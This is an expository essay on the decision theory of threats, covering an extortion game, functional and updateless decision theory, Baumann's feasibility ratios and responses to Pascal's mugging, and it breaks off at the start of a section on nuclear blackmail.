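# Refusing threats when enormous harm is cheap to threaten

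## What a threat costs and why an agent would refuse one

In game theory, a threat is a pledge to harm someone unless they comply with a demand, made by a party that would not otherwise want to do the harm. A man who says he will burn down a shop unless the owner pays him is making a threat, because he gains nothing from the fire itself. The owner isn't threatening her customers when she refuses to serve those who don't pay, since she is looking after her own interests. Kidnappers, blackmailers, ransomware gangs and nuclear powers all make threats in this sense. Economists and strategists have long studied when such threats succeed, while decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, ask how the threatened party should decide.

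One influential view is that an agent should refuse threats and be known to refuse them. A threatener who expects refusal has nothing to gain by threatening, so an agent with that reputation should rarely be threatened. This is reassuring as long as threateners have something to lose, as when someone would have to wreck a jointly owned firm to ruin a business partner. But an agent with the right machinery might be able to carry out vast harm with little more effort than typing a sentence. Nobody has settled whether refusal still protects anyone in that case. The disagreement depends on a few quantities, which a very small game can illustrate.

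### One extortion game

The game has two players, a threatener and a target. The threatener moves first and either makes a threat or leaves the target alone. If threatened, the target complies or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or drops it. Tobias Baumann, who studies how conflicts between powerful agents could cause enormous suffering, uses the same order of moves for one-shot extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

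| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | +g | −d |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener carries it out | −c | −H |
| Threat, refusal, and the threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

The gain g is what the threatener gets if the target complies, and d is what the target loses by complying. The two are usually equal when the demand is for money. The execution cost c is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, and the magnitude H is the harm the target then suffers. Each player measures gains and losses by its own values, so H includes harm to anything the target cares about, including other people.

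Suppose g and d are both 10 and H is 1,000. The threat has been made and the target believes it. The target loses 10 by giving in and 1,000 by refusing. An agent that decides act by act, taking the situation as it finds it, will give in whenever H exceeds d. It doesn't need to be sure that the threatener will carry out the threat. If it puts the chance at one in fifty, refusing still has an expected loss of 20. A threatener who loses nothing by raising H can therefore make up for almost any lack of belief by threatening a bigger harm.

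The target has reason to doubt the threat, because once it has refused, going ahead costs the threatener c and gains it nothing. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) finds that if the threatener has no way to bind itself, a threat that is costly to carry out extracts no money. If carrying it out would benefit the threatener, success depends on whether the threatener can repeat the threat after collecting a payment. A threatener with c above zero therefore needs some form of commitment, meaning a way of binding itself in advance that others can observe or predict, such as a device that goes off unless payment arrives or a reputation for following through. This is a real obstacle when c is large, but when c is 0.01, a reputation worth 0.02 is enough to make following through worthwhile.

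### Choosing a rule instead of an act

The case for refusing begins before the threat is made, with the kind of target the threatener would have left alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the target within 24 hours can stop it. The blackmailer predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The target now receives her letter and learns that the program is running.

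Causal decision theory, the standard account in academic work, ranks acts by what they cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. Agents who follow either theory pay, since the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer wrote to them because she could predict that they would pay.

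Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The blackmailer's prediction depends on the same function, because she made it by modelling how the agent reasons. So when the agent imagines refusing, it has to imagine a blackmailer who foresaw the refusal and sent no letter. It therefore expects to lose $1,000 if it pays and nothing if it refuses. The agent refuses, even with the letter in its hand, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends one.

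In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being a program that receives all its memories and observations as input and must return an output. He proposed choosing the output by its consequences everywhere that program or a logically equivalent one runs, including in a predictor's calculation. The program does not explicitly update its probabilities on what it has seen, and the approach later became known as updateless decision theory.

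In one of Dai's examples, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent, who has $100, to hand over the money. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent that would pay ends up with $5,050 on average, while one that would refuse ends up with $100, so an updateless agent pays. The approach therefore has no built-in bias against handing over money. An updateless agent refuses a blackmailer and pays the predictor for the same reason, which is that each policy does better on average.

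McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure compactly. Before any input arrives, the agent goes through every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs and computes

EU(f) = the sum, over possible histories E, of M(f,E) × U(E),

where M(f,E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it follows f, and U(E) is how much it values E. It keeps the best mapping, f*. When an input X arrives it returns f*(X) and does no further weighing.

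Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this policy selection, and they credit the philosopher David Gauthier with arguing for it in 1994. It means choosing the rule one follows in all situations, taking into account how others respond to the rule, instead of choosing each act separately. In the extortion game, the two rules to compare are "comply if threatened" and "refuse if threatened". If the threatener predicts correctly, the complier attracts the threat and loses d, while the refuser loses nothing. The size of H doesn't affect this comparison, because the refuser never suffers the harm.

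An agent that normally decides act by act could try to bind itself in advance to refuse threats, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents of both standard kinds would pay for the chance. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where this remedy fails. A blackmailer already has a copy of an artificial agent's original source code and uses it to predict what the agent will do. He wants $100 million and could threaten to release a computer virus that would cost each side at least $150 million. Before he decides whether to make the threat, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. A causal reasoner declines because it believes that nothing it does now can change what the copy does, and that if the copy would have paid, refusing will only bring on the virus. On one way of setting up the problem, it would even pay $49 million to prevent the rewrite. The reasoning that Soares and Fallenstein want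 to formalise assumes the copy must reach the same conclusion as the agent, so rewriting protects both. They concede that choosing among policies isn't enough, because the agent must also respect the logical link between itself and the copy, and they had no satisfactory formal account of that link.

Some philosophers deny that refusing a threat is rational just because refusers fare better. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 review, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a predictor that rewards people it expects to leave $1,000 behind. Most people who leave it go home with a million. Schwarz defends the older view that taking the $1,000 is still rational, because whoever takes it is certain to have $1,000 more than if they had left it. A person can therefore choose rationally and still belong to the group that fares worse. By the same reasoning, the target of a threat can grant that refusers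 do better overall and still think that giving in is rational once the threat has arrived.

Yudkowsky has put the opposite intuition bluntly, in a passage that a forum post, *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, quotes. An agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock does, and nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, so a capacity to respond to threats is not worth having. (The poster answers that some threateners would bomb the occasional rock to keep their other victims frightened.)

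When threats are easy to make, the dispute over the word "rational" matters less than one might expect. Someone who holds the older view can agree that an agent benefits from predictably refusing threats, provided the threatener predicts well and has something to lose. Problems arise when the threatener predicts less well or has less to lose.

### What the threatener stands to lose

A threatener can face two separate costs. The first, k, is the cost of making the threat, which may take preparation or damage the threatener's standing with others. The threatener incurs k as soon as it threatens, whatever the target does next. The second, c, is the cost of carrying out the threat, which the threatener incurs only after the target refuses.

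Start with k at zero. If the target complies with probability p, and the threatener follows through on every refusal, then it expects to gain pg − (1 − p)c. That is positive when p exceeds

p* = c/(g + c),

the break-even compliance probability. With g = 10 and c = 5, p* is one third, so the threat pays only if the threatener gives the target at least that chance of giving in. With c = 0.01, p* falls to about 0.1%. A slight hope will do. The magnitude H doesn't appear in the formula at all, and it enters the threatener's thinking only through its effect on p.

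This arithmetic doesn't matter to a refuser who faces a perfect predictor. Then p is zero and the threat earns −c, so any positive execution cost deters equally well, whether it is 0.01 or a million. A threatener who has to guess must be surer of refusal before it gives up when c is small. Suppose it has seen n agents of a certain type all refuse, and uses Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the chance that the next one complies as 1/(n + 2). If c is 5, two refusals are enough to deter it, but if c is 0.01, it takes a thousand. Each time the threatener carries out the threat, somebody suffers H. The thousand executions cost the threatener 10 in total, which it recovers from a single target who complies.

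When k, the cost of making the threat, is included again, the threat is worthwhile if p exceeds (c + k)/(g + c). A k of 1 raises the break-even point from 33% to 40% when c is 5, but from 0.1% to 10% when c is 0.01. If k is as large as g, no chance of compliance makes the threat worthwhile. Raising the cost of making threats therefore protects the target most when carrying them out costs almost nothing. Baumann warns in a footnote that a high cost of making threats could also lead threateners to increase the size of their threats and demands. The formula supports the point about demands. With k at 1 and c at 0.01, raising the demand from 10 to 100 lowers the break-even point from 10% to about 1%.

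A cheap threat, then, is one where both c and k stay small however large H becomes.

### When refusal fails to deter

Even a well-known refuser will face some threats, because threateners misjudge people and a few may not care what the target's policy is. If q is the probability that someone threatens a refuser and carries out the threat, the refuser expects to lose qH. If a policy of complying would attract a threat every time, a complier loses d, so refusing is better only when q is below d/H.

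Yudkowsky and Soares run this calculation for the Mechanical Blackmail problem. They assume the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. Refusing then loses $900 in expectation and paying loses $1,000, so their agent refuses, even after receiving a letter that could only have been sent by mistake. It pays at a slightly higher error rate, which the paper prints as 0.011%. This must be a typo for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 in expectation.

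Functional decision theory does not always favour refusing. If the error rate stays at 0.09% but the program does $1 billion of damage to the target instead of $1 million, refusing costs $900,000 in expectation. Paying still costs $1,000, so the theory recommends paying. It favours refusal where refusers come out ahead, and a large enough harm H can reverse that at any fixed error rate q. To keep the expected loss bounded, q has to fall as fast as 1/H, so if the harm is ten times larger, failures must be a tenth as frequent.

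If a threatener loses more by carrying out a bigger threat, q has a natural reason to fall as H grows, because a threatener with more at stake takes more care over whom it threatens. If c stays at 0.01 whatever H is, the threatener has no more reason for care over a billion than over a thousand. A low c also raises q by lowering p*. When p* is 99.9%, as in the Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer has to be almost certain that a refuser will give in before she threatens it by mistake. When p* is 0.1%, she only has to have failed to rule that out.

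Whether the deterrence argument applies also depends on how well the threatener can predict the target. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), functional decision theory seems most clearly applicable in fantastic scenarios where the predictor simulates the agent's thinking and so has an extremely accurate model of its decision function. The paper is more tentative about predictors who judge by category, based on how earlier participants behaved. A kidnapper who reasons that families usually pay is predicting by category, so one family's private resolve to refuse has little effect on what he expects. Even near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that a policy of refusing will protect the target. Baumann considers two programs that can simulate each other exactly and finds no obvious solution, because it is as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying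 out the threat as that the target's refusal deters it.

### Baumann's conditions

Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* covers the same subject, starting from the payoffs. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she ends up with $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses it, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. In the notation used here, g and d are 1,000, c is 500, H is 10,000, and p* is one third.

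He expects extortion to work well only if three ratios all favour the threatener. The first, r₁ = g/c, compares what she can gain with what she can lose. It should be above 1, which means the break-even probability p* = 1/(1 + r₁) is below one half. For Alice, r₁ is 2. The second, r₂ = d/(H − d), compares the target's loss from giving in with the further loss from holding out. It should be below 1, and for Bob it is about 0.11. The third, the threat ratio t = H/c, should be above 1, and here it is 20.

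Baumann varies the example to show how one bad ratio can make the threat ineffective. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, r₁ would be 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r₂ would be 9, and Bob might as well refuse and risk her pressing the button. If the button also wiped out all of Alice's money, t would be 1, and Bob would have trouble believing her. Baumann presents these as rules of thumb.

Targets can try to change the ratios. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her execution cost rises from $500 to $2,500, and H rises to $11,000 (Bob's balance can go negative). Her break-even probability rises from 33% to 71%. A credible counterthreat can therefore raise the execution cost of a threat, but the outcome is worse if it fails to deter.

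The last row is an invented example of a threat that takes little effort to make, with a demand of 10 and a harm of a million.

| Case | g and d | c | H | r₁ | r₂ | t | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 33% |
| Alice's button, with Bob's counterthreat | $1,000 | $2,500 | $11,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 71% |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1 million | $1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 99.9% |
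| The virus and the copied source code | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 0.67 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| A cheap threat | 10 | 0.01 | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 100 million | 0.1% |

Decision theorists argue for refusal with two blackmail stories, and in both the blackmailer has a lot to lose from the threat. The virus fails all three of Baumann's conditions and the Mechanical Blackmail fails two. These examples are a reasonable choice because a blackmailer with that much to lose acts only if she is sure of payment, which makes the role of prediction easy to see. But they are also the cases where deterrence is easiest, since a threat that takes little to make meets all three conditions by an enormous margin.

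Baumann does ask what happens if the threatener can choose the size of the threat. He assumes that a bigger threat costs her proportionately more, so that t stays the same, and suspects for that reason that she wouldn't necessarily pick an arbitrarily big one. The assumption does a lot of work. Take a threatener whose forecasts are right on average. She threatens only where the chance of refusal is below 1 − p*, which is g/(g + c). The expected harm per threat is therefore less than gH/(g + c), and so less than g × t. With Alice's figures the ceiling is $20,000, and it stays there if her button destroys a million dollars or a billion, as long as it costs her a twentieth of the damage. Fix her cost at $500 instead, and with a billion at stake the expected harm per threat can approach $667 million. (Both figures are averages over everyone she threatens. A refuser whom she mistakes for a payer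 takes the full H.)

It is an open question what a target should do without that assumption. Suppose that g is fixed, that c and k are positive but stay small however large H becomes, and that the threatener predicts the target well but not perfectly. A threat-resistant policy is a way of deciding, known or predictable to others, such that a threatener can't expect to gain by threatening the agent. Can such a policy, whether it always refuses or gives in with some chosen probability, also keep the target's expected loss bounded as H grows?

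## Pascal's mugging: enormous harm threatened in words

A spoken threat with nothing visible behind it takes about as little effort to make as a threat can. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the result is a tower of 3s more than seven trillion layers high, and the stranger's number has four.

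Almost nobody would pay him, but Yudkowsky worried about an artificial agent that takes expected values literally and multiplies the worth of each outcome by its probability. Such an agent needs a starting probability for the stranger's story. Solomonoff induction, a standard formal method, assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a computer program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. A world with wizards outside it would need a long program and would therefore start with a low probability. Yudkowsky points out that even if that probability were a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give pretty much 3↑↑↑↑3.

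If the target hesitates, the mugger can add another arrow to the number in a moment. If the extra arrow adds three bits to the program, his story becomes eight times less likely, but the threatened harm grows by a factor too large for anyone to write out in full.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he makes a promise instead of a threat. Pascal values happy days of life without limit, and his wallet is worth one of them. At first he sensibly resists. He might give a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money, but he thinks a return of 2,000 times is much less likely. The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise at all, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering 1,000 quadrillion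 happy days. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

The trick depends largely on asking Pascal for his probability before naming the amount promised. Peter Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replied that Pascal's confidence should depend on that amount. (He is not the Baumann who proposed the three ratios.) Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, objected that the amount was too small to cause real trouble, since he would readily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having the power to deliver it. He would need to be promised something like 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ for the problem to arise.

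In terms of the extortion game, nearly every such mugger is bluffing. He has no powers and never carries out the threat, so his execution cost c is zero. Making the threat takes him a few seconds. If that time is worth a cent to him and a successful threat gains him five dollars, he profits as long as more than one target in 500 gives in. A bluffer does no harm to those who refuse, so the target's difficulty comes entirely from the remote chance that this mugger can do what he says.

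### A blackmailer whose costs stay bounded

In a 2010 thread on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and decision theory, one commenter restated the problem without the magic. The commenter asked whether a blackmailer can create arbitrarily high expected disutility (the harm multiplied by its probability) for the target while keeping its own losses below a fixed limit, however large the threatened harm H is. If so, the blackmailer can extract as much as it likes from any agent that weighs unbounded harms by their probabilities. Solving the problem directly would require proving that the expected disutility of a single threat has an upper limit that doesn't rise with H.

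The commenter used Bayes' theorem to split the quantity into parts:

P(able | threat) × H = [P(threat | able) ÷ P(threat)] × P(able) × H.

"Able" means that the mugger can do harm H, and "threat" means that he says he will. P(threat) is the chance that he would say this whether or not he is able. For a number with a short name, such as 3↑↑↑3, this chance isn't very small, because a person can make only so many different threats in a hundred words. A number with no short name would make the threat more surprising and so more credible, but would take very long to say. P(threat | able) is the chance that someone with the power would make this threat. The commenter thought it wishful to assume that this shrinks as H grows. P(able) is the chance of having the power in the first place. The product stays bounded if P(able) falls at least as fast as 1/H, but if it falls more slowly, the mugger can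 make the product as large as he needs by naming a big enough number.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, dispute one of these steps. They argue that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so demanding one is evidence that the mugger doesn't have them. This is plausible, and it makes P(threat | able) smaller than P(threat). But reducing the probability by a fixed factor isn't enough. If powerful beings are a million times less likely than ordinary crooks to rob people in alleys, the mugger can make up for it by threatening a million times more harm, so the factor would have to grow in proportion to H.

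### How fast credibility has to fall

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue, and their Pascal at one point offers a formula that meets the condition. He puts the chance that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss at

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

The same formula gives the chance of x days of misery, which is about one in a billion for one day. Multiplying that chance by x gives the expected misery, which is always below one millionth of a day, or less than a tenth of a second. Nobody should therefore give up a wallet to a mugger, whether the threat is a million days of misery or a quintillion.

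Solomonoff induction doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the story of a mugger with real powers takes 1,000 bits to write down. Its starting probability is then about 10⁻³⁰¹. If he threatens a googol people, which is 10¹⁰⁰, the expected number of deaths is 10⁻²⁰¹ and the target can ignore him. If he instead threatens a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, naming the number might take 20 more bits, which lowers the probability to about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The expected number of deaths is then 10 to the power of (a googol minus 307), and subtracting 307 from a googol makes no noticeable difference.

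A forum post, *Pascal's mugging and Bayes*, argues that the condition must hold for any reasonable agent. If the probability f(N) falls steadily as the number of victims N rises, and the probabilities add up to 1, then f(N) has to fall faster than 1/N. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish the condition, for two reasons. First, the probabilities that Solomonoff induction assigns don't fall steadily, because 3↑↑↑3 has a short description and so gets a higher probability than most smaller numbers, which don't. Second, f(N) is the probability of one exact number, but a mugger who can kill more than H people can also kill H, so the relevant probability is that of being able to kill at least H. If f(N) is proportional to 1/N^1.5, which falls faster than 1/N, that probability is roughly proportional to 1/√H. Making the threat a million times larger then reduces the probability only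 a thousandfold, so the expected harm rises a thousandfold.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an online essay, argues against letting credibility fall much faster than 1/H, though that might seem safer. A mugger whose one big offer fails could break it into a billion small ones that each look acceptable, and the agent would accept them all. The essay therefore favours a probability that falls exactly in proportion to the stakes, so that splitting an offer changes nothing. This objection is weaker than it looks when applied to threats, because a billion threats take a billion times as long to make as one, so the mugger's effort is no longer bounded.

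Even when each threat meets the condition, the total is still unbounded. In Hiller and Hasan's version, Pascal guesses that the chance of being offered x days is 1/2ˣ, which makes his expected gain tiny. The mugger replies by producing a Boss, who has arranged that whenever the mugger would have offered x days, 2ˣ others silently promise the same. This cancels the 1/2ˣ, so every large value of x contributes almost a millionth of a day, and since there is no largest x, the sum is infinite. Pascal thinks the story is crazy and divides by 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum is still infinite. He can choose a steeper formula, but he admits that his only reason is to keep his wallet.

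### Making enormous influence improbable

Replying to the 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for a threat's credibility to fall in proportion as the threatened harm grows: a random person's claims probably have little to do with whether vast numbers of people suffer. *Pascal's Muggle* develops this into a "leverage penalty". If only a handful of people can ever control the fate of X others, then the chance that a person picked at random from everybody is one of them is at most about a handful in X. The condition that P(able) falls as 1/H then follows from this claim about how rare such positions must be.

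Yudkowsky tests the penalty with a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives. The target gives him one chance in a googolplex of telling the truth and declines. The mugger then tears open the sky, but this isn't enough to change the target's mind. Overcoming those odds would take on the order of a googol bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain only about a megabit per second after processing. The target can come to believe that the mugger is a wizard, but never that he will save that many people. Later, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They imply that humanity could have a googolplex descendants, so the target has to reject them too.

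Yudkowsky also offers a partial solution. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability then rises from 1/H to a billion over H, and the expected benefit of paying becomes a billion lives. The target pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying, and would have done the same for any other value of H. So a threatener gains nothing by adding arrows and has to produce evidence, which usually takes some effort. The penalty therefore protects the target only as long as convincing evidence is hard to produce.

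Yudkowsky himself wasn't satisfied and called the whole problem "wide-open". He found it odd to hand over five dollars at such odds, and thought that anyone who really saw the sky open should ask whether the original odds had been a mistake. He also wanted to keep the penalty for complexity, because a leverage penalty alone leaves an infinite sum over all the numbers a mugger might name.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a more practical worry. If the chance of affecting X people starts at 1/X, humanity should start by giving itself one chance in billions or trillions of doing anything about global warming. *Pascal's Muggle* has a good answer to this. Yudkowsky puts the starting odds at around 10⁻⁶⁸ that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived can determine the fate of 10⁸⁰ lives. Overcoming those odds takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room supplies far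 more. The penalty is too large to overcome only for numbers far larger than anything in the visible universe.

It is less clear that the penalty covers a threat against one person. In a comment on *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging*, another forum post, the mugger threatens to reduce the target's utility by 3↑↑↑3 times what five dollars is worth. Only the target would be harmed, so it isn't obvious why the target's position should be rare. Yudkowsky can count causes and effects instead of people, which would cover a very long punishment. But this would not protect an agent that could care that much about a single event.

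*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* defends penalties of this general kind as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It grants that an agent who adopts one will still take some bets that are unlikely to succeed, and that evidence may lead it to take more of them.

### Limiting how much any harm can matter

The simplest repair is to cap utility. If the target considers no harm more than a billion times as bad as losing five dollars, he will refuse to pay any mugger whose chance of telling the truth is below one in a billion, however much harm the mugger threatens.

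How well a ceiling on utility works depends on where it is set. In a thread called *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant points out that such limits are arbitrary and that the mugging still works if they are high enough. A low ceiling causes other problems. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an immortal that reaches its maximum utility after a million years and then starves to death because no action is worth anything to it.

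Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three flaws. The first is recklessness, which means that someone should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. The second is timidity, which means that they are allowed to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent with a ceiling on its utility is timid, which some people accept. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* leans towards such a ceiling, arguing that 3↑↑↑3 years is already long enough to go through every possible state of a human brain many times.

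A ceiling on utility hides a further problem when the threat is against other people. The target may refuse without much concern because the trillionth victim adds almost nothing to its calculation, but that victim still dies if the mugger is telling the truth. The ceiling limits the target's expected loss, measured by its own values, without reducing the number of victims.

### Threats that cancel out

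In his original wager, Pascal argued that a person should believe in God because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. A common reply is that many gods are possible, including some who reward only atheists, so their rewards cancel out. In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that this reply fails for finite numbers, because any difference between the probabilities gets multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

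Hiller and Hasan defend a version of the reply. In their example, another stranger in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused to pay. Pascal hadn't thought of this because the mugger had drawn his attention to only one remote possibility. They argue that for every remote outcome of paying, there is an equally likely and equally valuable outcome of refusing, so these outcomes give Pascal no reason to prefer either choice. They still count small probabilities when one choice makes a harm more likely than another does, as when driving a car slightly raises the chance of worsening climate change compared with staying at home.

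*Pascal's Muggle*, written ten years earlier, contains what is probably the best objection. The mugger is at least slightly more likely to make the threat if he means it. Even if refusing and paying had carried exactly equal chances of harm before he spoke, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they still did afterwards. Let δ be the chance of the harm if the target refuses minus the chance if it pays. Refusing then adds δH to the expected harm, which stays bounded as H grows only if δ falls at least as fast as 1/H. This is a new form of the condition from the 2010 thread. Hiller and Hasan give reasons to think that δ is very small, and perhaps to be unsure of its sign. They don't show that it keeps shrinking as the mugger adds arrows, and their mysterious stranger allows that Pascal should perhaps accept if the totals are unequal.

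### Checking the mugger's story

A second commenter in the 2010 thread made the more practical proposal to investigate first. The commenter argued that anyone who meets one genuine mugger of this kind will probably meet many more fakes, so a target who gives everything to the first mugger will have nothing left for the real one. An honest threatener should be glad to help the target investigate, much as an ordinary robber shows his knife. The second commenter threatened to blow up the sun unless the first gave $100 to charity, then asked whether destroying the moon as a warning would help, and the first said it would.

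This is sound advice where there is something to inspect. It also makes bluffing harder, because words alone are no longer enough. The first commenter replied that an investigation raises or lowers the probability, but the question is still whether probability times harm stays bounded. A mugger from outside the universe needn't offer anything to examine, and he can set a deadline. An agent that accepted his number might also use up everything it had on the investigation, which would be no better for it than paying him.

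Very small probabilities are hard to judge, and Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, works out what happens when Pascal allows for his own mistakes. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can't tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger promises enough to give him a 50% expected profit by his own estimate. If he guesses the higher figure, the offer is really worth about 0.75 of his wallet, and he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal concludes that he should turn away muggers who look honest and pay the ones who look especially dishonest. Allowing for error changes how big the promise has to be, but a big enough promise still succeeds.

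### Refusing because payers attract muggers

Yudkowsky wondered in 2007 whether his reluctance to pay came from an instinct against exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". A commenter on his post argued that if people can control someone's decisions by citing big enough numbers, everyone will start doing it once word gets around. Someone who gives up five dollars in response to such a threat would also have to give up a house or a year of freedom. The deterrence argument therefore gives the target a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on this particular mugger's credibility.

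In *Extortion and Pascal's wager*, Stuart Armstrong applies the refusal of extortion to religion. A god who threatens unbelievers with hell looks like an extortionist, though people usually present the wager as a fact about the afterlife. Armstrong thinks that even someone who assumes this god exists should ignore the threat, if the god reasons about policies as a functional or updateless agent would. That person may still respond to an offer of heaven, which Armstrong counts as trade. One objection in the comments is that many Christians regard hell as a plain fact, not as a punishment meant to change behaviour, so refusing deters nobody. Another is that a promise of eternal bliss is as overwhelming as a threat of eternal torment, and that Armstrong has no agreed way of telling trade from extortion.

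The distinction between offers and threats matters for policy. Russell's Pascal is delighted to learn that a gang is preying on people who think as he does, because more muggers mean more offers. Even when he commits to a plan in advance, he plans to accept. A target of threats would rather not meet muggers, so it can gain from a policy that keeps them away.

Refusing could be the better policy even against the largest threats, because paying may not prevent the harm. A known payer meets more muggers, and a mugger with real powers could take the money and kill people anyway. The earlier calculation assumed that paying prevents the harm, so refusing was better only when q, the chance that someone threatens a refuser and carries out the threat, was below d/H. That looks impossible with five dollars against 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths. But if q′ is the chance that the harm befalls a payer, the expected loss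 from paying is q′H plus the money. The money hardly matters when H is enormous, and refusing is better if q is below q′, whatever H is. The expected loss from refusing is still qH, which grows without limit as H grows unless q shrinks.

Refusal also probably would not deter the muggers who could carry out their threats. Nearly all muggers who want five dollars are bluffing and would have hurt nobody. A being who could kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people has little use for the money. The mugger in *Pascal's Muggle*, who makes a promise rather than a threat, wants a video of the encounter for a conference on decision theory, and a refusal might suit him just as well. A commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* favours defying muggers but makes an exception for a threat that looks unique, since refusing it would not prevent others.

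### Two problems in one story

Part of the difficulty remains even without a mugger. In an example from the same thread, the existence of monotheistic religion is very weak evidence for a god who tortures people forever if they steal from the cookie jar. An agent that takes every such possibility seriously might have to destroy all cookie jars, or do something equally strange because of some other remote possibility. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, the underlying fault is that the agent's expected utilities do not converge when possible harms and benefits grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The problem doesn't require a lie either. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, builds a mugging on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. A reputation for refusing threats can't help with a problem like this, because nobody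 is deciding whether to make one.

The other difficulty concerns incentives, and it arises even when the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose everyone agrees that a certain threatener has a one-in-ten chance of being able to kill a billion people. The target can easily calculate the expected harm, but paying will encourage the next threatener, who can threaten a larger number of people. *On expected utility, part 2* similarly treats the adversary in Pascal's mugging as an addition to the basic problem of small probabilities.

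| Response | Tiny probabilities | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage penalty | Bounds each threat for given evidence; needs a complexity penalty to bound the total | Removes the reward for naming bigger numbers, but not for producing evidence |
| Bounded utility | Works if the ceiling is low enough | Limits what a bigger threat can gain |
| Many muggers | Works only if the two sides cancel ever more exactly as H grows | Does not address them |
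| Investigating first | Changes the probability, but not how fast it falls with H | Makes bluffing harder |
| Refusing as a policy | Does not address them | Deters threateners who want payment and expect refusal |

For threats made only in words, the 1/H condition gives a conditional answer to the question the extortion game left open. If P(able) falls as fast as 1/H, and the mugger cannot produce stronger evidence, a refuser's expected loss from each threat stays below a fixed amount. This protection comes from the target's disbelief, not from deterrence. A threatener with a real device could remove that disbelief by showing the device to the target.

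## Nuclear blackmail, the doomsday machine and simulated victims

A target may need little evidence to believe a threat. In December 1958 a grey-haired woman passed a note to a bank teller in New York. It said that she had a glass of acid and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face and somebody would get shot unless he filled a bag with money. The teller saw about ninety customers and a glass of colourless liquid, and he handed over $3,420.

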